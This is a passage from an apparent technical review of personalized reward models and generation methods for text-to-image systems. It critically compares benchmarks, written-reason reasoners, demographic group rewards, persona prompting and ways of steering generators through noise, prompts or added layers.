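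PIGReward's lead over the older pooled rewards on Pick-a-Pic shouldn't be given much weight. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward all score between 49% and 51% there, though PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic and predicted 70.5% of choices in its own paper. The way the pairs were selected or scored must have put them at a disadvantage. Results on PIP are also hard to interpret because, as Lee and colleagues point out, it doesn't record what users disliked. The losing images in its pairs therefore can't be ones the users had rejected, and the difficulty of the test depends on where those images came from.

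### PreferThinker and its simulated users

*PreferThinker* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses five fixed headings, whereas PIGReward generates dimensions for each pair. The headings, which came from a vote among 100 people, are art style, colour, detail, art medium and saturation. From a user's liked and disliked images, the model produces a profile of likes and a profile of dislikes under these headings. It then scores each new image from 1 to 5 under each heading and adds up the scores.

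Real users have no known correct profile, so the team simulated users instead. They drew random likes and dislikes for 80,000 users and had a generator make images to match. For example, a user with the profile "manga, blush pink, fine detail" likes images that the generator made from those words. Claude 3.7 wrote worked judgements for these users, and the team kept 60,000 of them to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

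A second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model writes six answers to each question, and training makes the better ones more probable. An answer earns reward for the correct verdict, the correct format and a profile close to the true one. The team measures closeness by comparing the wording of the two profiles and the images that a generator makes from them.

PreferThinker predicts 92% to 97% of simulated users' choices, including those of users whose profiles were not in its training data. On 894 real users from Pick-a-Pic, it gets 65.7%, while PickScore, which uses no information about the user, gets 67.9%. The two-point difference between the models is within the margin of error, but PreferThinker's drop of nearly thirty points from simulated to real users is not. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to Pick-a-Pic's labels, which they say reflect general preferences. Yet each label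 is one person's choice, so information about that person's taste should have improved the predictions. They also acknowledge that the profiles' five visual headings leave out subject matter and the user's background, and that synthetic profiles may miss subtleties of real users' taste.

### Learning from likes and dislikes without written reasons

Mo, Ba and colleagues (2025), in *Learning User Preferences for Image Generation Models*, dispense with explanations. Their model, based on IDEFICS2-8B, takes a history of eight past choices and one new image, and returns two numbers, M⁺ for "like" and M⁻ for "dislike". Ordinary training would teach it to label each image correctly. Mo and colleagues add a contrastive loss, which compares an image the user liked with one the user disliked:

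$$L_{CP} = -\log\sigma\big(M^+_{\text{liked}} - M^+_{\text{disliked}}\big) - \log\sigma\big(M^-_{\text{disliked}} - M^-_{\text{liked}}\big)$$

The first term pushes the "like" number higher for the liked image, and the second pushes the "dislike" number higher for the disliked one. Both terms have the Bradley-Terry form. The model scores each image separately, so it can rank any number of images without comparing them in pairs.

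The model also puts ten learned vectors, called preference tokens, in front of every user's history. The tokens are the same for everyone, but the network can weight them differently for each user, much as PAL represents each person as a mixture of prototypes. The tokens raised accuracy from 35.7% to 37.5% on the task of finding the one liked image among four, where guessing gets 25%. Using five or twenty tokens instead of ten changed pairwise accuracy by at most half a percentage point. The tokens may well capture groups of similar users, but they account for little of the model's accuracy.

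The model scored 61.7% on pairs from 70 test users. The next table compares the three systems on their versions of Pick-a-Pic.

| System | Accuracy | Its untrained base model with history | PickScore on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGReward | 63.8% | 61.5% | 51.0% |
| PreferThinker | 65.7% | 58.0% | 67.9% |
| Mo and colleagues' model | 61.7% | 50.3% | 57.7% |

PickScore's accuracy varies by 17 points between the tests, so readers can't use the first column to rank the systems, though each row is still informative by itself. Training improved every base model, but only Mo and colleagues show a believable four-point lead over PickScore.

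Mo and colleagues also asked ten human experts to look at users' histories and predict their choices in 200 cases. The experts got 57.6% right and the model 60.5%. With 200 cases, the difference could easily be due to chance. More interestingly, both figures are low, so either eight choices don't reveal much about a person's taste, or taste determines the choice in few of these pairs.

### Do the reasons describe the user?

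Written reasons are attractive because users can read and correct them. A user who sees "prefers vivid colours" can object that she actually liked the close-up, which would be hard to do with a list of 50 weights. In PIGReward, the correction would reach the reward model, which works from the text. But the reasons are useful only if they are true, and there is little evidence that they are.

PreferThinker provides the cleanest test of whether writing out reasoning improves prediction. Xu and colleagues had the trained model answer without writing its reasoning first. Average accuracy on simulated users fell from 94.5% to 93.2%, and accuracy on Pick-a-Pic fell from 65.7% to 65.2%, a difference of about four pairs. The model had still learned from written judgements, which may have helped during training, but writing out its reasoning made little difference when it judged new pairs.

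Lee and colleagues report a far bigger effect. PIGReward scored 39.6% on PIGBench without step-by-step reasoning and 70.8% with it. But both versions used the untrained Qwen2-VL-7B as the reward model, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model trained to answer directly would need the reasoning. Also, 70.8% doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 53. It does match 51 out of 72, so the two versions may not have been evaluated on the same test.

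On Pick-a-Pic, written reasons seem to have lowered accuracy until both the reasoner and the reward model were trained. An untrained model given the user's past images directly predicted 61.5% of choices. When an untrained reasoner turned those images into text and an untrained reward model judged from the text, accuracy was 48.9%. Training only the reasoner gave 45.6%, and training only the reward model gave 50.0%. With both trained, the system was 2.2 points more accurate than the untrained model given the images directly. This is probably because the texts leave out much of what the images show, and most of the training goes into making up for that loss.

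PreferThinker's training also suggests that a model can get better at predicting choices without describing the user any better. Without a reward for accurate profiles, reinforcement learning raised the share of correct verdicts by 3 to 9 points in all four groups of simulated users, while the accuracy of the profiles fell slightly in every group. If the verdicts had depended closely on the written profile, they should not have improved as it got worse. Adding the profile reward then improved both, so the two are still related.

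The way these systems learn to explain their judgments is another reason for doubt. PIGReward's reasoner is always told which image won, and Claude had both the user's profile and the correct answer when it wrote PreferThinker's training examples. A capable language model can find something to praise in either image. If Maria picks an image that is both more saturated and more tightly framed than its rival, the written reason may mention only the colour, and nothing in the text shows that this was a guess.

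For simulated users, a researcher can compare the predicted profile with the true one. Real users would need a different check, such as showing Maria a saturated wide shot and a muted close-up. If the reason is right, she should choose the wide shot. So far, the reasons in both systems are best treated as plausible hypotheses, because predicting a choice correctly doesn't confirm the reason given for it. Similarly, PAT's accurate predictions for artificial users didn't show that it had recovered their true weights.

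### Cost and data compared with a fitted vector

No study covered here compares one of these systems with a fitted weight vector on the same users. PAT's 77% on Pick-a-Pic is well above the 62% to 66% in the table, but most of PAT's users had made more than 60 choices, and its training and test pairs probably shared prompts. Shared prompts could also inflate the accuracy of a model that reads eight examples, if one of those examples came from the same prompt as the test pair.

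Models that read examples should have an advantage with new users. Such a model has already learned which tastes tend to go together, so it might infer a liking for anime from two choices, whereas two choices would barely move a 50-weight vector from the population average. PIGReward's accuracy rose steadily as the user's history grew from one choice to eight. However, *Personalize at Test Time* argues that profiles from vision-language models may be inaccurate for histories that are short, long or mixed, though it offers no measurements of this.

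Both approaches need a lot of shared data before they can serve any users. PAT used a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model to label 50,000 images, then trained a small scoring network. PreferThinker needed 1.36 million generated images and about 600 GPU-hours of training. Maerten and colleagues trained their predictor on LAPIS and PARA as well as PAMELA. The predictor needs no fitting for a new user, but it relies on an eight-billion-parameter text model to encode the user's demographic details and the description of each image.

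The biggest difference is how long each prediction takes. PAT scores an image with one pass through an image encoder and a small network, so it can pick the best of 100 images by scoring each once. A system that compares pairs needs at least 99 comparisons. Xu and colleagues measured 0.8 seconds per judgement for PreferThinker without written reasoning and 12.9 seconds for GPT-4o, so 99 comparisons would take about 80 seconds and 21 minutes respectively. Speed matters more for steering a generator, which may need many judgements for a single picture, than for grading a finished set of images, which researchers already do with vision-language models. Lee and colleagues avoid this delay by using PIGReward's judgements to train a model that rewrites the user's prompt, so the slow comparisons happen before the user asks for an image.

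A longer history also makes the prompt longer. Sixty past choices would add 120 images to the prompt of a model that takes images directly, or sixty written reasons to the prompt of PIGReward's reward model. PAT's user vector stays at 50 numbers however many choices the user has made.

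## Taste described in words or inferred from a group

A reward model that learns from a user's choices has no data about a new user. A developer can ask the user to describe their taste, or guess it from a fact such as their age or country. Both methods give the model a starting point before the user's first comparison, but both are less reliable than they seem.

### Comments instead of clicks

In *ViPer*, Salehi, Shafiei and colleagues (2024) have users explain their taste once, before they generate anything. Users pick some images from a set of about 50 in varied styles and write freely about what they like or dislike in each. Eight detailed comments can be enough. The argument for comments is that a click gives only one verdict on a whole image. In a comment on pixel art in cool colours, a user can say that they like the colours but hate the pixel art.

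A vision-language model then turns the comments into a list of liked attributes and a list of disliked ones. The team compiled about 500 attributes in 20 categories, such as texture and colour palette, from suggestions by several language models. They chose not to have users tick attributes on this list because that would be tedious and some attributes are hard to picture without an example.

No dataset paired real comments with real lists of attributes, so the team simulated 5,000 people with randomly drawn likes and dislikes. GPT-4 wrote comments that each person might make, with some typos and sarcasm, and the team trained the vision-language model on these comments.

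The two lists steer Stable Diffusion without any further training. Its text encoder E turns text into numbers, and ViPer shifts the prompt's numbers towards the likes and away from the dislikes:

$$p = E(\text{prompt}) + \beta\,\big(E(\text{likes}) - E(\text{dislikes})\big)$$

ViPer makes a similar correction at every denoising step. The user sets its strength, β, with a slider from 0 (no personalization) to 1 (full effect). Stable Diffusion's text encoder accepts only 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it sometimes misses part of a long list of preferences. A single list also describes some people's tastes poorly, because someone might like pastel watercolours and neon street photographs but not neon watercolours. Xu and colleagues included simulated users with several distinct tastes in the PreferThinker data.

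Twenty people took part in ViPer's user study. Each commented on 8 to 20 images, then ranked eight images for each of 12 to 15 prompts. In the first test, one image was personalized for the user and the other seven came from ordinary Stable Diffusion XL. Users ranked the personalized image first 86.1% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. But they may simply have liked ViPer's more stylized look, and might have liked it even in images personalized for someone else.

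The second test deals with this problem because the other seven images were personalized for other users. People still ranked their own image first 65.4% of the time. Even with only twenty people, that is too far above the 12.5% expected from random ranking to be luck. However, participants knew what they had written, and some may have recognized, for example, a gloomy, muted picture as the one made from their comments.

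Salehi and colleagues also trained an automatic judge that takes a user's liked and disliked images as input. In the second test, it picked the user's own image 71.6% of the time. They take the similarity between this figure and the human one as evidence that the judge can stand in for users. But similar totals don't show that the judge and the users made the same choices on individual prompts. With these percentages, both could have picked the user's own image in as few as 37% of cases.

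The later *Personalize at Test Time* builds PAT's 50 dimensions from ViPer's list of attributes, but learns each user's weights from choices instead of comments. The paper argues that detailed annotation is a considerable burden on users.

### What people say and what they choose

Dropping the comments saves users effort but also changes what the model learns about them. Salehi and colleagues noticed that users sometimes favoured details in other people's images that they had never mentioned in their own comments. The researchers also acknowledge that some people find it hard to describe their taste.

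Economists call what people say they want "stated preferences" and what they actually choose "revealed preferences". *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) uses the usual term for the gap between them, "hypothetical bias", and explains why researchers still use both. Revealed preferences come from real choices, but hidden factors can influence both the choice and the situation in which someone makes it. With surveys of stated preferences, researchers can vary one thing at a time and ask about situations that have never occurred. The paper also notes that the two kinds of data usually come from different people, which makes the gap hard to measure.

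Direct measurements of this gap for images seem scarce. The closest evidence is *Reflective visualization and verbalization of unconscious preference* (2008), an experiment in which people tried to explain their preferences among artworks. Diagrams of their preferences and group discussion helped them notice preferences they had been unaware of, especially when they talked about their weak preferences. This suggests that a comment written alone in a few minutes will leave things out. But the experiment didn't test how well people's explanations predicted their later choices, and the group may have influenced the explanations as well as drawing them out.

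When what people say they like differs from what they choose, their choices aren't necessarily the better guide. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) had young adults divide coins among types of social media content to show what they valued. Their allocations were closer to the feeds they later assembled themselves than to feeds designed to maximize engagement. This isn't surprising, since both tasks involved deliberate thought. Still, quickly clicking on the brighter of two images may be more like responding to an engagement-maximizing feed than like choosing a picture to hang on a wall.

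Even an accurate description usually leaves out how much each preference matters. Suppose Maria and Ana both say they like muted colours and tight framing. In a weighted-sum reward, Maria's weights are −1 for saturation and 0.5 for tight framing, while Ana's are −0.5 and 1. They compare a muted wide shot with a close-up that is one unit more saturated and one unit tighter. Maria's reward for the close-up is 0.5 lower, so she picks the wide shot 62% of the time. Ana's is 0.5 higher, so she picks the close-up 62% of the time, a difference that can't be predicted from their identical descriptions.

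Choices, by contrast, may not show which feature the user liked, as in the earlier example of an image that was both muted and tightly framed. A single comment would make this clear. Comments and choices should therefore work best together, with comments used to identify the features that matter and choices used to set their weights. A good test would collect both from the same people and compare how well comments alone, choices alone and the combination predict those people's choices on new prompts.

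### Scoring an image for an age band

Group labels require even less effort from the user. Maerten and colleagues use their PAMELA predictor, which normally scores images for one person, to score them for an age band. They average the learned vectors e of everyone in the group g and add a numerical version d of the group's demographic profile:

$$\bar{e}_g = \frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{u \in g} e_u, \qquad r_g(x) = f(x, \bar{e}_g, d_g)$$

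Because the predictor f is a transformer, the average vector may represent a viewer unlike anyone in the group. If f were a weighted sum, scoring an image with the average vector would give the average of the members' scores.

They then used these scores to steer an image generator. A language model proposed variations of a prompt, and the predictor picked the one whose image scored highest for the target age band. Images steered for younger users were consistently more saturated. The language model's instructions didn't mention age, so any associations it learned about young people are unlikely to explain the result.

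But the paper supports this finding only with example images and does not measure saturation over many prompts. Its user study tested images steered for six individuals but none steered for an age band, so it is unclear whether younger people prefer the more saturated images.

Steering can also turn a small difference between groups into a large one. Suppose 55% of younger users have a saturation weight of 2.2 and the rest have −2.2, while the shares are reversed for older users. The average weights are then 0.22 and −0.22. Optimizing images for the highest score under these averages gives every younger user saturated images and every older user muted ones, which is the wrong kind for 45% of each group. A striking contrast between two steered images is therefore a poor measure of how much the groups differ.

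The age, gender and nationality fields also add little to the predictor's accuracy. Removing all demographic information lowered pairwise accuracy for unseen users from 70.6% to 70.3%, averaged over PAMELA, LAPIS and PARA. Removing only the user vectors raised it to 71.9%. Maerten and colleagues suggest that without these vectors the predictor relies more on demographics, which helps with new users. They don't report a version with neither input, so the improvement may only mean that a vector borrowed from similar users lowers accuracy.

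### Whose taste does an average contain?

Pooled rewards such as HPSv3 also push images towards high saturation. Based on the age result, Maerten and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the taste of dominant annotator groups.

If most annotators came from a group that slightly preferred saturated images, a pooled reward could learn a small positive weight for saturation, which steering would then exaggerate. But the paper doesn't show that younger people dominated the training data for these rewards, or that a more balanced set of annotators would have produced a less saturated look. Steering towards any imperfect score can also push an image too far. Images steered with Q-Align, another pooled model, became less realistic and followed the prompt less closely, which probably doesn't reflect any age group's taste.

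Chen and colleagues, who searched for traits linked to unusual taste, provide more direct evidence that average ratings depend on who rated the images. They left one demographic group out of training at a time, then tested how well the model predicted that group's average ratings. Depending on the group, the rank correlation ranged from 0.486 to 0.835 for photographs and from 0.292 to 0.746 for artworks.

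The size of the groups could explain much of this range, though. PARA has about 25 ratings per photograph, and photography experts supplied only 2% of the data, or about one rating for every two photographs. The experts' average for a photograph is usually just one person's rating, which is much harder to predict than an average of many. In the same study, the predictions of a model given only the image correlated at 0.875 with average ratings of photographs but at 0.570 with individual ratings. The lowest group result, 0.486, isn't far below the figure for individual ratings. Grouping by gender produced the largest groups and some of the best results, which also fits this explanation. A fairer test would compare groups with equal numbers of ratings per image.

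Chen and colleagues' model can also score images directly for a group. Its input includes the mix of traits among the viewers, such as 60% women and 40% men, and it treats a single user as a group of one. For individual ratings of photographs by users seen in training, the best version reached a correlation of 0.741. But PARA records age, gender, education, experience with art and photography, and five personality scores for only 438 people. That many traits could identify a person almost as precisely as a name, so the model may have learned individual tastes rather than group tastes. When it predicted the individual ratings of people from a group left out of training, the correlation was only 0.448 to 0.590.

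### The viewer's country and the country in the picture

PAMELA's predictor takes the viewer's nationality as one of its inputs, but reward models built around the viewer's country or culture are hard to find. One obstacle is limited data. LAPIS records 44 nationalities among fewer than 600 people, an average of about 13 people per country. With so few, a model's predictions for a country could easily reflect the taste of only two or three people.

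Most work on culture in image generation concerns the country shown in the picture. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (Chang and Chen, 2026) uses the Bradley-Terry loss to train a reward model on pairs of images from CulturalFrames, in which annotators rated scenes from their own country. The model receives a fixed instruction to check for authentic local customs and objects and to penalize stereotypes, followed by the prompt and image.

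The model ranked 83.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 72.5% for GPT-4o and 68.0% for PickScore. The other models weren't trained on these pairs, which the paper acknowledges may explain part of the gap. The team also removed the 9% of pairs with the closest human scores. There are more than three pairs per prompt on average, and the paper doesn't mention keeping each prompt's pairs together when splitting the data, so some prompts may appear in both the training and test sets. Accuracy fell to 74.7% when the team removed the instruction at test time, but this probably overstates how much the instruction matters, since the model was trained with it.

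Chang and Chen's model takes no information about the viewer, so it gives an image of a Brazilian family eating feijoada, a bean stew, the same score whether the viewer is Brazilian or Japanese. That is sensible for judging accuracy, such as whether the beans should be black, but it doesn't help predict which picture a Japanese viewer would like better. *Culture-TRIP* (2025) also deals with accuracy, rewriting prompts so that generators draw things such as a Vietnamese ao dai correctly.

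### Asking a model to play the viewer

A developer with no ratings from a group could ask a vision-language model to answer as a member of that group, for instance as a 25-year-old woman with a university degree. *AesBiasBench* (Li, Po and colleagues, 2025) tested such persona prompts with 19 models and the photographs in PARA. The models judged each photograph's technical quality and overall appeal, and named the emotion it evoked.

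The benchmark's measure of stereotyping compares the answers for each identity with the average over all identities, and is zero only if the answers are the same for every identity. Real groups may differ, so a score above zero isn't always a sign of error. The team therefore also compared the models' answers with those of PARA's real raters.

Naming an identity in the prompt often increased the bias, especially for emotions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted more fear from women, younger people and people with less education. The models' emotional judgements were closest to women's when the prompt gave no identity, but moved towards men's when it stated the gender. Larger models generally showed less stereotyping and agreed better with people.

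More recent models also struggle with personas. In *Telling Is Not Seeing*, Chen (2026) compared personas with real people, using Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and several open models. The study tested eyesight and subtitles, not taste in images. In the test closest to taste, viewers chose between line breaks for subtitles. Each viewer's persona gave their language, age, gender, level of English and hearing, but the personas barely differed from one another and didn't bring the models' answers closer to the viewers'.

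The eyesight tests suggest why. Gemini named 61% of the objects in photographs blurred to a certain level, close to people's 59%. When it was instead given the sharp photographs and a persona with the matching eyesight, it named nearly all the objects. Yet the models could estimate fairly well how blur affects people, so a model can predict how a group responds without being able to respond like one of its members. It may therefore work better to ask a model what share of 60-year-olds would choose image A than to tell it to choose as a 60-year-old, though Chen didn't test this for taste.

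Chen also usefully requires any persona to predict at least as well as a simple rule that uses the same facts. For taste, the rule could be the average rating from real people of the same age. A persona that can't beat this average adds nothing, even if its answers sound convincing.

### How many choices is a label worth?

The main objection to group rewards is that they replace one average with several. Someone whose taste differs from that of most people their age is no better off than under a pooled reward. They may be worse off, because the system now gives them a different picture based on a stereotype.

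Image generators already respond to demographic labels. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) found that adding a demographic cue to a prompt for an object, such as a car, changed the object's design. Prompts without a cue produced images most similar to those for middle-aged, white and male users. A generator can produce such differences without evidence of what these groups like. A group reward trained on people's ratings is based on better evidence, but it can still exaggerate small differences between groups when it is used to steer a generator.

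Defenders of group labels can reply that a label is only a first guess, which the user's choices will correct. How quickly that happens depends on how informative the label and the choices are. Suppose each user prefers either saturated or muted images, and picks the preferred kind nine times in ten. If a share p of the user's group prefers saturated images, the log-odds that this user does too are

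$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + (n_{\text{saturated}} - n_{\text{muted}})\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}$$

where the n's count the user's choices of each kind. Each choice shifts the log-odds by 2.2. If 80% of the group prefers saturated images, the label contributes 1.39, or about 0.6 of a choice. If 55% does, the label contributes 0.20, less than a tenth of a choice. Even with the 80% label, a single muted choice raises the chance that the user prefers muted images from 20% to 69%.

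Real choices are less clear evidence of taste, because images differ in many ways at once. If users picked the preferred kind only 60% of the time, the 80% label would give as much information as about three and a half choices, and the 55% label as much as about half a choice. A strong label could help with a user's first few images, but a weak one would help very little.

A person's choices can correct a group label only if the system shows them some images that go against it. If older users see only muted images, their choices can't reveal that one of them prefers saturated ones. The label should also have less influence as choices accumulate. PAMELA's predictor uses a person's demographic profile however many images they have rated. For users whose ratings were already in its training data, removing the demographics raised accuracy slightly, from 73.1% to 73.8%, so the profile may have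 been making those predictions worse.

A developer can also infer groups from users' choices, as PAL does with its prototypes and PIPE with its user types. These groups divide people by taste, and nobody has to reveal their age or nationality. But the model can't assign a user to a group until they have made some choices, and it may fail to identify a small group whose choices barely affect the training loss. With declared groups, a developer can recruit enough people from a minority and check how well the model serves them.

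The two approaches can work together. A declared label, such as age or country, could set the initial odds that a new user belongs to each discovered type, and the user's choices could then update those odds. If the types were equally common in every age group and country, the label would have no effect, so a 60-year-old and a 20-year-old would start with the same odds.

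## Turning a personal reward into images

A personal reward can rank finished pictures, but keeping the best-scoring one from a batch works only if the batch contains a picture the user likes. If a user likes muted pictures and the generator makes one only once in 50 tries, a batch of ten has an 18% chance of containing one, however accurately the reward predicts the user's taste. To get muted pictures reliably, a developer has to change the generator, its starting noise, or the prompt.

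### Training the generator with a user as input

Dang and colleagues' PPD method trains one generator for all users and gives it a description of the current user alongside the prompt. It needs no separate reward model. To produce the description, LLaVA-OneVision, an open vision-language model, processes four of the user's past choices, each with its prompt, the chosen image and the rejected one. The activations from one of the model's inner layers serve as the description.

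To check that these vectors differ between people, the team trained a classifier to identify which of 300 users a vector came from. The right user was among its top 16 guesses 90% of the time, compared with about 5% for random guessing. This doesn't prove that the vectors capture taste, because the four examples include the users' own prompts, and the classifier may recognize users by the subjects they ask for, such as dragons.

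Generators normally consult the prompt through cross-attention, which lets each part of the picture draw on the words most relevant to it. PPD adds a second cross-attention for the user vector and sums the two results:

$$Z = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK_{\text{text}}^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_{\text{text}} + \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK_{\text{user}}^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_{\text{user}}$$

Q comes from the image being generated, the K's and V's come from the prompt or the user vector, and d is the number of values in each query. Training changes only the added layers. The team sometimes replaced the user vector with zeros during training so that the generator also works when no user is specified.

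The training loss is a version of DPO. Nobody can easily calculate how probable a diffusion model makes a given image, so the loss uses the model's error in predicting noise instead. For an image x and user u, let

$$e_u(x) = \lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, c, u, t)\rVert^2 - \lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t, c, t)\rVert^2$$

Here ε is the noise that turns x into the noisy version x_t at step t, and c is the prompt. The generator in training makes the prediction ε_θ, and a frozen copy of the original makes the prediction ε_ref. A negative e means that training has made the generator better at reconstructing this image for this user. The loss for a chosen image x⁺ and a rejected image x⁻ is

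$$L = -\log \sigma\big(-\beta\,[\,e_u(x^+) - e_u(x^-)\,]\big)$$

where β is a positive weight that can vary with t. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with −βe as the reward. If Maria and Tom choose opposite images from the same pair, a loss without u would pull the generator both ways on identical input. With u, the inputs differ, and the generator can learn both preferences.

Dang and colleagues first tested this on three artificial users, each of whom always chose the image with the higher value on one automatic score. For the user who chose by aesthetic score, the shared generator raised the average score from 5.33 to 5.92, while a generator trained for that user alone reached 6.42. For the user who chose by HPSv2, the shared generator raised the score from 23.9 to 27.5, and a dedicated generator reached 28.6. The shared generator therefore achieved about half of the dedicated generator's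 gain in the first case and about three quarters in the second.

For real users, GPT-4o looked at four of a person's choices and judged which of two new images that person would prefer. PPD beat Stable Cascade, the generator it started from, in 83% of comparisons for 277 seen users and 78% for 192 unseen users. The overall figure of 81% is consistent with these two, but the paper's abstract gives 76% for new users and doesn't explain the difference. With one prompt per user, the margin of error for unseen users is about six points either way, so this discrepancy matters little. A bigger limitation is that Stable Cascade had no preference training, so PPD's wins include any general improvement as well as any personal one.

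Most of the work happens in training, before anyone uses the system. The team trained on Pick-a-Pic's roughly 800,000 pairs, and a developer would have to repeat this for each new generator. After that, the system needs to process only four pairs, once, for each new user, and generating a picture takes little more work than before. The four pairs are selected at random regardless of the prompt, though, so someone who asks for a portrait may get a picture based on four choices between landscapes.

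### A generator for merchants

*Sell It Before You Make It* (Lin, Li et al., 2025) describes PerFusion, a personalized generator for fashion designs at Alibaba. A merchant types a description such as "dress, v-neck, slim-fit", receives several pictures and selects the designs worth selling. The merchant lists those designs online and makes each one only after enough customers have ordered it.

PerFusion represents a merchant by facts such as product style and price level. A small network combines these facts, so "minimalist and expensive" can mean something different from "minimalist" and "expensive" taken separately. A trainable copy of part of the generator then uses the result to adjust the picture at each denoising step.

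Because merchants choose from a whole group, the loss compares each selected image p with all the rejected images n at once:

$$P(p \text{ beats every } n) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_n e^{\,r_n - r_p}}$$

With a single rejected image, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. If three rejected images each score 1 lower than the selected one, the probability is 48%, although the selected image would beat any one of them 73% of the time. Training therefore keeps widening the gap until the selected image scores well above all the rejected ones.

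The live results are impressive, but they don't measure the effect of personalization. Compared with human-designed items in the same shops, the generated items had a 17.8% higher click rate in search, a 13.4% higher click rate in recommendations and a 17.3% higher purchase rate. These are relative increases, so a click rate of 2% in search would become about 2.4%. There was no test against a generator that ignores the merchant. The clicks also come from shoppers, while the model represents merchants' tastes. Lin and colleagues credit the attractive computer-generated fashion models in the pictures and the faster design cycle, which fell from months to days. In a blind comparison, eight fashion experts rated the human designs slightly higher, at 1.77 out of 2 against 1.67 for the generated ones.

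PerFusion also has a reward model, which on Alibaba's data ranks a selected image above a rejected one about 96% of the time, compared with 71% for the best existing model. Much of this gap may come from training on Alibaba's product images, which the existing models probably weren't trained on. The paper tests versions that use the merchant's features in only part of the model, but not one that leaves them out entirely. On Pick-a-Pic, PerFusion's reward model beats PickScore by only about two points.

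### Searching the starting noise

PAT, whose 50-weight reward an earlier section described, leaves the generator unchanged and looks for better noise. Stable Diffusion 3.5, the generator in *Personalize at Test Time*, can run without adding randomness along the way. The same prompt and starting noise then always give the same picture, so the user's reward is a function of the noise. PAT repeatedly moves the noise z in the direction that raises this reward fastest:

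$$z \leftarrow z + \ell\,\nabla_z\, r_u\big(c, M(c, z)\big)$$

M is the generation process from noise to picture, and ℓ is the step size. To find the direction, PAT generates the whole picture, scores it, and works backward through every denoising step to calculate how each number in the noise affects the score. It does this 30 times for one image.

Each of those runs takes 30 denoising steps, so a picture needs about 900 steps where ordinary generation needs 30, and tracing the effects back adds more computation. All of this must be repeated for every new picture. PAT also needs access to the generator's internal calculations, which companies that sell images through an online service usually don't provide.

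The search stays close to its starting noise. With PAT's optimizer and step size, each number in the noise can move by roughly 0.15 over the 30 rounds, while the numbers typically lie between −2 and 2. Many small, coordinated changes can still alter a picture noticeably, but PAT refines one random draw, and a very different draw might have suited the user better.

The researchers generated ten images for each of 631 Pick-a-Pic users. GPT-5.5 wrote a profile of each user's taste from ten of their recorded choices, then judged which of two images fitted the profile better. The table gives the share of comparisons that each method won against plain Stable Diffusion 3.5.

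| Method | Where taste enters | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PAT | Starting noise | 63.0% |
| PPD, as reproduced by PAT's researchers | Generator | 58.5% |
| Written profile added to the prompt | Prompt | 55.7% |

With 6,310 images per method, sampling error is probably only a point or two, so the ranking is unlikely to be due to chance. But a reproduction may be less well tuned than the original, and this one used a different generator and a different vision-language model. PPD's drop from 78% in its own test to 58.5% here probably also reflects the judge's instructions. GPT-5.5 was told to ignore which image looked better made, so general improvements counted for less.

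The test doesn't compare PAT with generating many ordinary images and keeping the one with the highest personal reward. The compute used for one PAT image could produce at least 30 ordinary images. If choosing among those did equally well, developers could skip the gradient search and use the reward with any generator.

### Rewriting the prompt

Adding a written profile to the prompt takes the least compute of the methods in the table, but the profile interferes with the request. In Dang and colleagues' examples, the resulting images reflected some of the user's taste but often lost the requested subject.

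Maerten and colleagues instead search for a better prompt, using the same loop as for age bands. The language model Llama 3.1 8B writes 20 variations of the prompt, FLUX.2 makes a picture from each, and the PAMELA predictor scores the pictures for the user. The best prompt and its score go back to the language model, which writes 20 more. The loop runs for up to five rounds, stopping early if the score fails to improve twice in a row. The language model receives no information about the user except these scores.

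A full search generates 100 pictures at 50 denoising steps each, or 5,000 steps for one final image. The search needs no gradients, so it would work with a generator available only through an online service. The user can also read and change the final prompt, which isn't possible with optimized noise.

The search can change what a user asked for, even though the instructions told the language model to preserve the original content. One prompt asked for raw concrete walls with fig trees and hanging plants. For one user, two independent searches both moved the scene to a city street, and for another, both moved it to a mystical forest. Maerten and colleagues take this agreement between searches as a sign that the predictor reliably guides them towards a user's taste. The agreement does show that the predictor's scores are stable, but a consistent error would also produce it. A person who asked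 for a concrete wall may not want a street, even if they usually like pictures of streets.

Lee and colleagues do this search in advance, while training PIGReward's prompt rewriter. The rewriter writes two versions of a prompt for a particular user, SDXL makes an image from each, and PIGReward predicts which image the user would prefer. DPO then makes the rewriter more likely to produce the prompt behind that image. After training, making an image takes one rewrite and one run of the generator.

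The people whose rankings make up PIGBench compared these images with images from the original prompts and from Promptist, a rewriter that aims at general appeal. The paper describes the personalized prompts' win rate as substantially higher. A second comparison, judged by PIGReward itself, is weak evidence because the rewriter was trained to do well on PIGReward.

### Starting without a prompt, or asking again

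All of these methods assume that the user has asked for something. *Recommendations Beyond Catalogs* (Patron, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents REBECA, which works more like a recommender system and, without a request, creates pictures that a user might enjoy. The team trained it on photograph ratings from FLICKR-AES, counting a 4 or 5 as a like and keeping only users with at least 100 likes.

REBECA first converts each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes its content and style. A small diffusion model learns to produce embeddings for a given user and rating. Given the user's identity and the rating "like", it produces an embedding for a new image. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which needs no further training, then turns this embedding into a picture using an add-on that accepts image embeddings.

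At each denoising step, REBECA exaggerates the difference that the user makes:

$$\tilde{\varepsilon} = (1+\omega)\,\varepsilon(\text{with user}) - \omega\,\varepsilon(\text{without user})$$

This equals the prediction without the user plus (1 + ω) times the difference between the predictions with and without the user. Patron and colleagues set ω to 10, which multiplies the difference by 11. They note that a higher ω makes the pictures fit the user better but also more alike. A user who mildly likes flowers could therefore get a long run of flower pictures.

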